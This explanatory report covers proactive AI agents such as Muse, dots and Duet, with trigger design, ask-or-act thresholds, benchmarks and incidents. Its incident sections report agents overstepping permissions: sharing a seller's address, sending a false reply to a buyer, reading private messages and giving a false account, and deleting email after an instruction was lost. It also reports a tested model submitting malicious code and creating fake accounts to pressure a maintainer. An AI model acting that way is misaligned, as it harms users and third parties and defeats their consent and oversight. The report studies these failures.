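# Proactive AI agents that watch the web and act for their users: responsibility, consent, cost and trust

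## What is a proactive AI agent?

A proactive AI agent is an AI system that can start a task without being asked to do that task, whereas an ordinary chatbot waits for somebody to type a question. It is *always-on*, meaning that it keeps running, or can wake itself, between conversations. It reads the inboxes, calendars and websites that its user has given it access to, and starts work when it finds something that seems to need doing. It may just send a reminder, or it may email a stranger, make a booking, negotiate a price or make a payment. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each launched an agent of this kind for individual users in September or October 2026.

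These products are built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write, summarise and reason in words. On its own, the model only produces text. An agent adds software that gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a browser or a mail account. The model writes out which tool to use next, the software carries out that step and feeds the result back, and the cycle repeats until the job is done or the model needs something from the user. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Associated Press, ABC News, 2026) illustrates the difference between a chatbot and an agent with a message from a coworker. A chatbot can help to word the reply, while an agent can in theory receive the message, work out what the user might want to say and send the answer itself.

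The loop works in the same way whoever sets it going, and agents differ a good deal on that point.

### Four grades of initiative

Suppose a user wants to rent a flat, but only in Mill Street. She asks an agent what is to let there, and it searches the listing sites, reports two flats and stops. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, worked this way. It had its own computer and could do a job from start to finish, but only after someone asked. One sample request in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) was to plan and buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four.

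She can schedule the search so that the agent repeats it at eight every morning without her asking. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), the company added this feature to the browser extension of its model, Claude, in November 2025 and to its desktop agent, Cowork, in February 2026. Since July 2026, Cowork's scheduled tasks have run even when all of the user's devices are offline. The user still chooses the task and the time, so she would miss a flat that is listed at nine and gone by noon.

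An agent that reacts to events closes that gap. She tells it what condition to wait for, such as a new two-room listing in Mill Street below a certain rent, and what to do when the condition is met. A *trigger* is whatever makes an agent start work, whether an event, a time of day or a reminder the agent has set for itself. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) announced agents for teams, which can be started by more than one kind of trigger. A team can run them on a schedule or, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT*, place them in the messaging app Slack to respond to requests as they come in.

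At the highest grade, the agent chooses the task. The user once mentioned that she would love to live in Mill Street, but never asked for a search. Weeks later, the agent reads in her mail that her landlord will not renew the lease. It finds a flat in Mill Street and drafts a request to view it on a Thursday afternoon when her calendar is free. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an early tester of dots, OpenAI's proactive agents, had forgotten to bill a publication. His agent noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it.

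Strictly, only this last grade meets the definition, because an agent that runs on a schedule or at a specified event is still following an order the user gave in advance. But the distinction is blurry and depends on how the order is worded. "Tell me when a two-room flat in Mill Street goes up" leaves the agent almost nothing to decide, while "Keep an eye out for anything that might help with my move" leaves it to judge which sites to watch and whether a neighbour's post about a spare room deserves a message. OpenAI's own use of dots is a borderline case. Riley writes that when someone reports a bug in the company's Slack, the agents start investigating right away. An onlooker could not tell whether a person set that rule or the agents inferred it.

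### Initiative and autonomy

Initiative describes who starts a task, and autonomy describes how much of it the agent then does without *approval*, meaning the user's yes to one particular action before it happens. Approval matters most for *consequential actions*, which change something outside the agent's own workspace, such as sending, buying, deleting or disclosing. A product can have plenty of initiative and little autonomy, or the reverse, though people often confuse the two.

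ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, had high initiative and low autonomy. The OpenAI executive Simo explained in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* that Pulse went through a user's chats, feedback and connected apps, such as Gmail and Google Calendar, once a day and delivered updates the user hadn't asked for. It decided what to bring up but took no further action. The "follow a plan" mode that Anthropic added to Claude's browser extension in November 2025 is the opposite, with low initiative and high autonomy. The user asks for a job and approves a plan, and Claude then carries out the whole workflow within the approved limits without asking again until it has finished.

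In the flat hunt, these two designs go wrong in different ways. An agent like Pulse tells the user in the morning that a flat is free, and if she has lost interest, she has wasted a few seconds. With "follow a plan", she asks for a viewing this week and approves a plan that looks sensible. The agent then writes to six letting agencies in her name, and although she started the task herself, she has not read the messages they receive.

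OpenAI gives its agents, called dots, the least power to act when they have the most freedom to choose their work. During what the company calls proactive research, a dot looks for ways to help that nobody has assigned. Its connections to the user's apps are then read-only, so it cannot send messages or change anything. Riley and Southern (2026) reported this limit in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*. A dot can do much more on work the user has assigned.

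People worry about agents that combine high initiative with high autonomy, such as one that finds a flat overnight, writes to the landlord and pays a holding deposit before the user wakes up. None of the three companies presents its product this way, but users can move towards that combination by giving *standing permission*, an advance yes to a class of future actions, such as requesting a viewing of any flat in Mill Street. An agent's *scope of authority* is everything the user has allowed, case by case or in advance. In *Profoundly Proactive*, Siegler (2026) wrote in October that many early adopters already have their agents do certain tasks automatically in the background, but he gave no numbers.

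It can be hard to tell from a product's description how much it does without approval. According to Anthropic's *Claude Duet*, the product page for the company's proactive agent, Duet "waits for your ok when it matters", but the phrase leaves open who decides what matters. In a sample conversation on the page with the owner of a café chain, Duet has already filled in the form for a health permit, and it pays the $640 fee only after the owner approves. It then reports that it has asked the county for an inspection on one of two dates. The conversation shows no approval for that request, though an advertisement may well leave out a step.

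### The four parties

When the agent writes to the landlord in Mill Street, it acts for the *user*. Agency law, the law about acting on behalf of others, calls this person the principal. The *provider* is the company that builds and runs the agent. The landlord is a *third party*, meaning a person, business or website that the agent deals with and that did not choose to use it. There is usually also an intermediary, such as the listing site that carries the advertisement or the payment firm that moves the deposit.

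These go-betweens differ in how far they have agreed to the arrangement. Stripe, a payments company, has agreed to a lot. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse can pay through Link, a wallet built by Stripe, which generates a one-time card for the purchase and extends its buyer protections to what the agent buys. A listing site may have agreed to nothing, with the agent appearing as one more visitor loading its pages. In that case, the site is as much a third party as the landlord.

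The people a proactive agent contacts can't always tell whom they are dealing with. A landlord who receives an email may not know that software wrote it. Muse can also make phone calls for its users, but *Meta Muse uses human staff for some functions* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites reporting by 404 Media that Meta hands some of these calls to its own staff. A letting agent who answers may therefore be talking to a Meta employee while the user thinks a machine is making the call.

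### From Siri to Muse, dots and Duet

The voice assistants Siri, which Apple put on the iPhone in 2011, and Alexa, which Amazon launched in 2014, mostly waited for commands. Siegler, an investor and blogger who has tested several of the new agents, regards the ability to work unasked as the big break with that generation. He argues that people who can ask for anything often cannot think what to ask for, or try one idea and then stop, and that an agent gets them started by making the first suggestion.

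When OpenAI announced Pulse, Simo wrote that most agents still needed to be told what to do. The real breakthrough, she argued, would come when an assistant understood a user's goals and helped without waiting for a prompt, as human assistants do for the wealthy. She said the average US household spent nearly 20 hours a week on domestic work, logistics and errands. That figure is a better measure of the potential market than of Pulse's usefulness, because Pulse could mention an errand but could not run it.

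Two smaller projects came before the large companies' agents of autumn 2026. OpenClaw is open-source, so anyone can download the code and run it, and a user who does so takes on part of the provider's role. Instinct, a startup's assistant, messaged its users unprompted from the outset to tell them what it could do for them. Siegler thinks Instinct "in a way" began the present wave, but notes that OpenClaw gets much of the credit.

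Meta followed with Muse, announced on 8 September 2026, which people message in its own app or in WhatsApp. Muse keeps working on a goal after the user closes the app and comes back when something changes. It also draws on what it remembers. In one of Meta's examples, it turns a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a grocery list and recalls friends' dietary restrictions before the dinner invitations go out. On an earnings call on 21 October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people had set up a Muse agent and that about a quarter used the service on any given day (Shao, 2026, *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet*). The daily share is more informative than the total, because people may set up a free agent just out of curiosity.

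OpenAI launched dots on 29 September. Each dot works in a browser on a computer that OpenAI hosts for it, and plugins let it reach over 4,000 apps, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. In *Dots opens up*, the technology reporter Ortiz (2026) calls herself one of the biggest sceptics of agents. She set up a dot on a whim, gave it no further input and began to receive observations that "honestly amazed" her. This is one person's experience, and she does not describe the observations, but an agent that acts only on request cannot offer this kind of use.

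Anthropic came last, releasing a research preview of Duet for professionals and small-business owners on 21 October. *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) explicitly uses the term "proactive agent". Duet looks for things like unpaid invoices and drafts the reminders without a prompt. Shao explains that it checks connected accounts only every few hours because the checks count against the user's ordinary Claude allowance, and continual checking would use it up much faster. In the flat hunt, the user could miss a viewing because of that delay.

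Access has widened quickly since the launches. Meta expanded Muse to the UK on 24 November. In *Meta expands Muse to the U.K*, Hutchinson (2026) described ongoing security concerns about the user data Muse may be accessing. OpenAI opened dots to its cheaper Plus plan on 2 December. The table below draws on Meta and Hutchinson for Muse, Riley and Ortiz for dots, and Shao and Anthropic for Duet.

| Agent | What it does unasked | What waits for the user | Who can use it |
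|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | Makes suggestions from remembered details | Sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase | People in the US, Canada and the UK; adults only at launch |
| Dots | Looks through connected apps, read-only, and prepares work | Purchases | ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers, now including the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland; business customers |
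| Duet | Sends a morning briefing, checks accounts, drafts replies and reminders | Payments and emails, in Anthropic's examples | US subscribers to Claude Pro and Max, through a waitlist |

Dots can now also sign in to websites with stored passwords, and a new activity view lets users watch, stop or redirect the agents' background work. Ortiz reports that OpenAI plans to give each dot its own email address and is working on having dots join meetings, take notes and start follow-ups. Companies that use ChatGPT can try dots in their workspaces at no extra cost until 13 January 2027, when OpenAI will turn them on by default. Meta is using its older products to bring people to Muse. Instagram will prompt users to let Muse sort through their saved posts, according to *Meta is bringing Muse to Instagram* (Bell, 2026).

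## How does an agent notice a change and decide whether to act?

An agent that is looking for a flat in Mill Street is idle for most of the day. A language model runs only when other software calls it, so that software has to start the agent and give it the current contents of the listing sites. The agent then decides whether anything there is worth telling the user about, and stops until the next call. Most of these checks should end without a message, and the hard part is deciding which ones should lead to one.

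### From the trigger to the next wake-up

The simplest trigger is a timer. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, a new installation of OpenClaw sets up a "Proactive check" that normally runs every 30 minutes. The check waits until the agent has no other work and sends anything worth reporting to the owner. Nous Research's agent, Hermes, has a similar timer that a user can attach to a conversation. In the example in its *Session Heartbeats*, the agent checks a piece of software every ten minutes and reports meaningful changes. An agent that checks a property site every 30 minutes has a one-in-three chance of missing a flat that is listed for only 20 minutes. Checking more often reduces that risk but takes more computing.

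An event notice is a signal from another service that starts the agent. A mail server can send one as soon as the landlord's email arrives, so the agent reacts at once and does no work in the meantime. A listing site may not offer such notices. The agent then has to keep loading the page and looking for differences, which programmers call polling. ChatGPT's Scheduled Tasks can run once, repeat on a schedule, start at an event or monitor something for changes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*.

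*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary request can also lead to unrequested work. For example, a user asks the agent to compare two flats, and it finds that her proof of income has expired. *ContextAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) goes further by having a language model monitor images and sound from a wearable device and judge when to offer help. The user can't know in advance when the model will do so. She can know when a fixed rule such as "any email from the landlord" will trigger, but that rule will miss a message from the landlord's sister.

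When the agent wakes, it has to fetch the current state of whatever it is watching, and this can fail. The site may have logged it out, shown it a test that blocks bots or loaded only half the page. These failures are easy to miss. An agent looking for flats, for example, may read an error page as an empty list and report nothing, so the user assumes there is nothing to let. In OpenClaw, a check that finds nothing new ends silently, but one that breaks down still counts as a failure.

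The agent finds out what is new by comparing the page with the version it stored last time. It can compare a short fingerprint of each version, but the fingerprint changes with every new advertisement or view count. On a page of flat listings, it can extract only the address, rent and number of rooms, which works until the site changes its layout. A language model can read both versions and describe the difference whatever the layout, though it may miss a changed digit in the rent. It also matters when the agent replaces the stored version. If it overlooks a new flat and then saves the page as the latest version, later checks will not detect that flat as new.

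A real change still has to matter to the user, and the agent judges this from what it remembers of her goals. A dot starts with what ChatGPT already remembers about its user, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. To see that the new price matters to her, the dot has to connect it with the earlier purchase. It then checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once she approves.

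Memory goes out of date, however. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* warns that users may get tips for a project they have already completed. If the user in the flat hunt signs a lease over the phone on Tuesday, the agent may have no record of it and request a viewing on Wednesday. It has detected a real change, but it is working towards a goal she no longer has.

To plan, the agent needs to know what the user allows as well as what she wants. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a trip in the calendar. The agent may check a database for the supplies she needs and a file for permission to buy them. Missing supplies can be reason enough to remind her, but not to buy them without permission. Plans also go out of date. The viewing slot that was free when the agent made its plan may be gone by the time it writes to the landlord.

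Dots and Muse both run a separate check before the agent carries out its plan, according to Meta (2026) and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Even a permitted action can go wrong halfway. If the letting agency's form registers the request and then stops responding, an agent that tries again will book two viewings.

Afterwards, the agent should record what it read, decided and did in its *activity log*, so that someone can trace an action later. Meta promises that Muse will show people everything it has done and plans to do. The agent needs the log too, to check whether it has already told the user about a flat. OpenClaw removed a feature that suppressed duplicates when it moved its periodic checks to a new system, and it warns that the same update may now arrive repeatedly. If an agent checks every half hour, one flat could produce 48 alerts a day.

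Finally, the agent sets its next wake-up. If the landlord promises an answer by Friday, the agent needs a reminder for that day. Each periodic job in OpenClaw has private notes that the agent can read and update during a run, but a note saying "look again on Friday" does not wake the agent, so the follow-up needs its own scheduled job. If the agent forgets to create one, the task stops without an error message. Muse runs its timed jobs on a cloud computer that it shares with the user, along with the sub-agents it starts for parts of a task. Sheasha (2026) admits in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that when Meta's developers first gave the software their inboxes and calendars and let it run unattended, this "didn't always work out as planned".

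### Rare changes and false alarms

Errors in the comparison add up because the agent repeats it so often. Suppose it checks a listing page every hour for 30 days, or 720 times, and one suitable flat appears in that time. The agent detects a real change 95% of the time and raises a false alarm in 1% of the checks where nothing relevant has changed. These rates are invented, but most people would think them good.

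Over the month, the user can expect 0.95 true alerts (1 × 0.95) and 7.19 false ones (719 × 0.01). When her phone buzzes, there is only about a 12% chance that there really is a flat. If the agent watches 20 such pages, she gets almost five false alerts a day.

False alerts outnumber true ones because real changes are so rare. Detecting every real change would hardly improve the ratio. To get one false alert per true one, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.13%. Checking only every four hours would cut false alerts to fewer than two a month, but the user would miss more of the flats that go quickly.

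A better method is for the agent to reload the page a minute later and alert her only if it finds the change both times. She can then expect 0.07 false alerts a month, and detection falls only to about 90%. This assumes that errors in the two checks are independent. A rotating advertisement that caused an error in the first check may well have changed by the second, but an agent that mistakes a parking space for a flat will probably do so both times.

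The relevance check filters the alerts further. If it removes nine in ten of the original false alerts and wrongly drops one in ten true ones, the user gets about 0.72 false alerts and 0.86 true ones that month. People may give up on a product that filters badly. Siegler expects users to turn off an agent that is too proactive or whose suggestions feel creepy, though he found in his early tests that Muse and dots strike the balance well.

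### When to act, ask or stay silent

Even when the flat is real, the user may not want the agent to do anything. The Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz dealt with this uncertainty in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the program can take the next step. Horvitz's test system, LookOut, read each email that a user opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that she wanted to see her calendar or schedule something. It had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on the probability, it did nothing, asked her, or filled in an appointment for her to check.

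To derive the threshold for acting, let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action. Horvitz assigns a value to each of four outcomes, since the agent either acts or does not and the user either wants the action or does not. Only two differences between these values matter. If she wants the action, acting is better than silence by some gain, *B*. If she does not, acting is worse than silence by some loss, *L*. An agent that acts therefore gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *L* with probability 1 − *p*. Acting beats silence when

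*pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or *p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*).

Suppose the agent is deciding whether to accept a flat on the user's behalf. Horvitz gives no numbers, but say accepting has a gain of 10 if the user wants the agent to accept and a loss of 90 if not. The threshold is then 90 / (10 + 90), or 0.9, so the agent should accept only if it is more than 90% sure that the user wants it to.

The agent can also ask first. Suppose that a question costs the user 1 in time and attention, and that the agent then does exactly what she answers. If she wants the flat, she gets the gain minus the cost of the question. If she doesn't, she loses only the cost of the question. With silence counted as zero, the expected values are:

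- Stay silent: 0
- Ask: 10*p* − 1
- Act: 10*p* − 90(1 − *p*) = 100*p* − 90

Asking is better than staying silent when 10*p* − 1 > 0, which means *p* > 0.1. Acting is better than asking when 100*p* − 90 > 10*p* − 1, which means *p* > 89/90, or about 0.989. The table compares the three options at different levels of certainty.

| Probability that she wants it | Stay silent | Ask | Act | Best choice |
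|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | −0.5 | −85 | Stay silent |
| 0.50 | 0 | 4 | −40 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 0 | 8.5 | 5 | Ask |
| 0.995 | 0 | 8.95 | 9.5 | Act |

At 95% certainty, acting is better than staying silent, but asking is better still because it removes a small chance of a large loss. In general, if a question costs *C*, the agent should ask when *p* is between *C*/*B* and 1 − *C*/*L*. The lower threshold doesn't depend on the possible loss, since a correct answer prevents it, and the upper one doesn't depend on the gain, since the user gets it whether the agent asks or acts. Once *C* reaches 9 in this example, the two thresholds meet and asking is never the best choice.

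The same user can reasonably want the agent to be more certain before some actions than others. If the agent only adds a tentative viewing to her calendar, the harm from an unwanted entry might be 2 instead of 90. With the other values unchanged, the agent should act as soon as it is more than 50% sure. Duet and dots prepare drafts unasked but wait for approval before sending an invoice or making a payment, and this difference in harm is a reason to work this way.

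An agent can also do only part of a task when it is unsure. When LookOut could not tell which day an email meant, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and left the rest to the user. Users could set the two thresholds or enter their own values for the outcomes.

### Where the thresholds can mislead

The calculation works only if *p* is calibrated. When the agent is 99% sure, the user should want the action 99 times in 100. If she wants it only 90 times in 100, acting is worth 0 on average, while asking is worth 8. LookOut took its probability from a classifier built for one narrow question. A language model can write that it is 99% sure about any action, but the number may have little to do with how often it is right.

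Calibration at this level is also slow to check. At the upper threshold, one action in 90 is unwanted. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that, a user would need to see about 270 actions without an unwanted one, which would take about three months if her agent acts three times a day.

The user also has to answer correctly. Suppose she doesn't read the questions carefully and approves one in ten unwanted actions. Each question then risks the loss of 90, and the value of asking falls from 10*p* − 1 to 19*p* − 10. The agent should now ask only when the user is more likely than not to want the action (*p* above about 0.53), whereas before it could ask once *p* passed 0.1.

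The loss from asking a question also varies. If the user is in the middle of difficult work, an interruption might count as a loss of 5 instead of 1, and the agent should then ask when the probability that she wants the action is between 0.5 and 0.944. The lower threshold rises, as one would expect, but the upper one falls, so the agent takes more actions without a busy user's approval. This strange result follows from keeping the loss from an unwanted action at 90. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action also does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which pushes the threshold for acting back up.

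The example also counts only the user's losses. If the agent accepts a flat by mistake, the landlord may turn away another tenant. Counting a loss of 90 for the landlord as well would raise the upper threshold to about 0.994. Asking the user does not protect the landlord in the same way, because the user may agree to something that benefits her at other people's expense.

### Tests of proactive agents

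Researchers have only recently begun to test whether language models can make these judgements. *Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) simulated events on a user's computer and had a model propose tasks in response. Its benchmark, ProactiveBench, covers coding, writing and everyday tasks. A second model, trained on people's decisions to accept or reject suggestions, scores the proposals. The paper's trained agents reached an F1 score of 66.47%. F1 is high only if an agent makes few unwanted suggestions and misses few wanted ones. Models from 2024 are long out of date, and the test involved little searching. *Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) introduced PROBE, a benchmark that hides the problem in a large collection of documents, so the agent has to search for it before choosing what to do.

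Unlike the 2024 benchmark of the same name, *ProactiveBench* (2026) tests whether models ask for help. It contains questions about images that a model can't answer until a person does something, such as moving an object that blocks the view. Models tended to decline to answer or make something up instead of asking. Hints made them ask more often but barely improved their accuracy. In Horvitz's terms, they neglected the option of asking, though a question about a hidden object is far simpler than one about a user's wishes.

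Pei and colleagues had people judge the agents' decisions. They invented 50 users, each with mail, calendar, chat, contacts and a wallet, and used a language model to help write eight scenarios for each user. In each scenario, four to six events happen in sequence, and nobody asks for help. At each point, the agent sees the events so far, can look things up in files and a database, and then gives one response or does nothing. Twenty annotators judged 800 responses from each of ten models. They accepted a response if it offered useful help that was based on evidence, came at the right time and stayed within the user's permission. They also accepted silence when the agent was right not to act.

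Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 72.9% of its responses acceptable, and Claude Opus 5.5 followed with 69.8%. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, reached 56.6%, and the weakest model, GPT-OSS-20B, reached 30.4%. Annotators rejected 3,575 responses, and 61% of those came too early or went too far. Early interventions were almost three times as common as late ones.

The two best models did nothing in about 30% of their responses, while seven of the other eight did nothing in 5% or less. The benefit of restraint is clearest in a comparison of two Gemini models that faced the same situations. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 29 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. This added 6 points of acceptable interventions but lost 21 points of acceptable silence, so it did worse overall. Restraint isn't enough to make an agent good, though, as the small model Qwen 3.5 9B shows. It did nothing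 in 21% of its responses, but the annotators accepted only 41.5% of what it produced. The larger Qwen 3.8 27B intervened more and did better.

Agents also did better when they looked things up. Annotators accepted 59% of reminders from agents that had read a relevant file or database record, and 41% of other reminders. The gap shrank to about 9 percentage points when Pei and colleagues adjusted for differences between models and situations.

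Among the interventions that were well timed but still failed, reminders tended to offer too little help, while executed actions tended to go too far. In one family scenario, a stored permission allowed the agent to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen 3.8 27B sent only those words, and the annotator accepted the message. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning. The annotator rejected this longer message as excessive, although it was probably more informative.

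These results come from models in simulated apps, not from Muse, dots or Duet, and invented scenarios can't show how often such mistakes happen in daily life. The annotators had similar backgrounds, and only one person judged each response, so another group might judge some of them differently. The main score also weights all failures equally, so a premature reminder counts as much as a premature payment. Horvitz's calculation would give the payment far more weight. A model with a slightly lower score could therefore be the better choice for a user who lets it spend money, if it makes fewer mistakes with payments.

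### Timing, interruption and trust

An agent can also wait, as LookOut did. Horvitz measured how long several users read a message before they opened the scheduling tools, and found that they spent longer on longer messages, up to a point where the time levelled off. LookOut used this pattern to delay its offer until the user had probably finished reading. Waiting can make a question much less disruptive. If the disruption counts as 1 during work but only 0.2 over dinner, the range in which the agent should ask grows from 0.1–0.989 to 0.02–0.998. But waiting until dinner is a bad idea if the flat will be gone by noon.

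Oh and colleagues tested timing over longer periods with a simulation called Proactivity-Gym. It has ten scenarios, each lasting seven to ten simulated days, in which the agent's actions affect what happens later. A language model plays the user, who may allow the agent to finish one task alone but want to review another. They tested nine models with up to three harnesses each (the surrounding software that gives a model its tools and memory), for a total of 23 combinations.

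Claude Opus 5 was the best at finding and doing useful work, averaging 65.1 points out of 100. But it put urgent work first and postponed the rest in only 51.7% of cases, and every other model did so in less than 20%. Claude Opus 5 also acted with the degree of independence the user preferred in only 52.4% of cases, and the others in 39% to 51%. The researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning for these tests. When they turned it up to the highest setting for GPT-5.6 Sol, the quality of its work rose from 50.0 to 58.9 points, but its trust scores, which reflect how well it judged how far the user wanted it to go, levelled off.

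Oh and colleagues also asked 30 students and professionals to read scenarios and say what help they would accept. They accepted correct help only 26.7% of the time when it competed with work they were already doing. They accepted help prepared overnight 97.8% of the time, even though it needed corrections the next morning. In another case, immediate help took only ten minutes to review and interrupted nothing else, but 64.4% still preferred to have it done overnight. All the participants knew language models well, and none had to use the agent day to day, so the exact percentages may not apply to ordinary users. But the gap between 26.7% and 97.8% is so large that timing probably matters a good deal outside the study too.

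The participants also read week-long records of an agent's behaviour and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. In one record, the user of a language-learning app tells the agent always to get her confirmation before adding a review session to her calendar. It asks first on the second day, but on the fourth it adds a session without asking and tells her afterwards. The slot is free and the entry is correct, so she loses nothing. Across the records, trust fell by 1.86 points on average when an agent that had respected the user's wishes stopped doing so, and rose by 1.27 points when an agent's behaviour changed for the better.

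When an agent behaved well, overstepped once and then behaved well again, participants' trust started at 4.43 and recovered only to 3.43, although they found its last action entirely appropriate. Two language models that rated trust in the simulation hardly reacted to such overstepping, and their ratings depended mostly on the quality of the work. A company that relies on such automatic ratings could therefore overlook a fault that bothers people a great deal. The loss in Horvitz's formula should be larger than the direct damage, because an unwanted action makes the user less willing to accept help she would have wanted later.

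## What goes wrong when agents take real actions?

In Oh and colleagues' study, an agent lost people's trust by adding a harmless calendar entry. When an agent deals with the outside world, its mistakes can also affect people who never chose to use it. A widely reported case from September 2026 began with a computer keyboard for sale in Toronto.

### The Toronto keyboard sale

Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology online, was selling an MX Keys Mini keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse, Meta's AI agent, deal with the buyers. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, describes this as an experiment to see whether the agent could spare him some bargaining. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, writes that Robb had handed over his Marketplace listings for the day.

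Muse accepted an offer that Robb later called a "lowball price". When the buyer asked for the address, Muse gave it to him and agreed to a pickup. The buyer reached Robb's building at about 9:15 p.m. and sent several messages, but nobody came down. At 9:27 he received the reply "Yep I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb wasn't available. He left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

Robb learned of all this late that night, when Muse sent him a message that called the 9:27 reply "my auto-reply" and took the blame for it. By then Muse had also apologised to the buyer in Robb's name and suggested trying again another day. Robb told Muse to ask him before arranging any pickup in future. He didn't blame the buyer, who, he wrote, "did exactly what 'I' told him to do".

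The times and the account of the buyer's anger come from Muse's message. Landymore (2026), in *Man Says Meta's Muse AI Gave His Home Address Out to Strangers*, points out that Robb never saw the man. Landymore's headline uses the plural "strangers", and Robb wrote that Muse had told "people" his address, but the detailed accounts describe only one buyer. Robb also wrote that the man had shown up "at my door", but Robb lives in a building with security, and the buyer seems to have waited outside.

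### Had Robb already given permission?

David Singleton, who works on Muse at Meta, replied publicly that he had contacted Robb to investigate. He added that when Meta had looked into similar reports, it had "consistently learned that Muse was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". Robb disputed this and said that Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there.

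Sood (2026) notes in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Singleton's reply doesn't explain what happened in Robb's case. But Sood also thinks Robb's account and screenshots are not enough to show that Muse overstepped a permission. Meta later contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong, and Sataua reports that Robb and the buyer made amends.

The central question is whether Robb gave Muse a standing permission that covered what it did. "Handle my listings" could mean "answer questions and bring me the offers" or "sell the keyboard". Considering Muse's actions one at a time helps, because permission for one may not cover another.

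Accepting a price is the easiest of Muse's actions to defend, because Robb wanted to avoid bargaining and an agent that can't accept offers would leave most of it to him. If he set no minimum, Muse had to guess what he would take, and it guessed too low.

It is harder to judge whether Muse had permission to share Robb's address. A buyer who collects a keyboard needs to know where to go, so one can argue that permission to arrange a sale includes permission to say where the seller lives. But Muse could have given only the neighbourhood until Robb agreed to the sale. Robb also couldn't take the address back afterwards, whereas he could have apologised and withdrawn from a sale at a bad price.

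Agreeing to a pickup also commits the seller to being somewhere at a certain time. Muse could have permission to sell the keyboard without knowing whether Robb would be home that evening. It needed to check his calendar or ask him, and even an empty calendar would not have shown that he was home.

The reply at 9:27 is a different problem. Even if Meta's investigation found that Robb had approved the price, the address and the pickup, Muse would still have told a man waiting outside that Robb was there when he wasn't. If "auto-reply" is an accurate description, the cause may have been a simple rule for answering buyers quickly, with no check on where Robb was.

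Whether and when Muse asked for permission also matters. Landymore writes that Robb heard nothing until the buyer had left. Robb later said, in a statement Constantin takes from Mashable, that Muse did not ask until the buyer had shown up, so Muse could have asked between 9:15 and 9:38. If it did, Meta could say that Muse had asked for permission, but by then the buyer had the address and was standing outside. Robb's exact instructions and a complete activity log would settle most of this.

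### Four other incidents

Jason Aten, a writer for the magazine Inc, was discussing the new iPhones with his podcast co-host when Muse sent him a notification. The notification suggested turning the conversation into a column, offered to put together research, and pointed out a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday. Aten said he had never let Muse read his messages and remembered explicitly choosing not to. According to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission*, Muse lied about what it had done when he questioned it.

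The suggestion was relevant and came at a useful moment, and Muse offered to do the research instead of simply starting. Aten objected to Muse reading the messages in the first place. Reading is not a consequential action, so a product that asks for approval only before consequential actions would not have asked him. The case rests partly on Aten's memory of what he chose during set-up, and people can forget what they have agreed to on a phone. The phone's permission settings would be better evidence.

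"Lied" may also be the wrong word, because an agent can give a false explanation without intending to deceive. When a user asks why the agent did something, the language model may produce a plausible explanation without checking any record of what happened. Aten can't rely on the answer either way.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described on X how the AI agent OpenClaw had started deleting her email. She had asked it to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent ran out of room for the text it was working with. It then replaced the earlier conversation with a shorter summary, a step known as compaction, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the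 computer.

Yue had explicitly withheld permission, but her instruction existed only as a sentence in the conversation, and the agent stopped following it once compaction removed that sentence. Weeks of success on the test inbox did not reveal this weakness because that inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

In October, Wilkins (2026) wrote in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* that Muse was exposing sensitive chat logs to the public and that people needed no hacking expertise to see them. Such a leak can come from the way a company builds its product, even if the agent never decides to disclose anything. An agent with better judgement would not have prevented a fault of that kind.

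The most alarming behaviour occurred in a test that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). In July, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reports that no harm resulted. The model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off, so the test isn't a good guide to how often a consumer product would do this.

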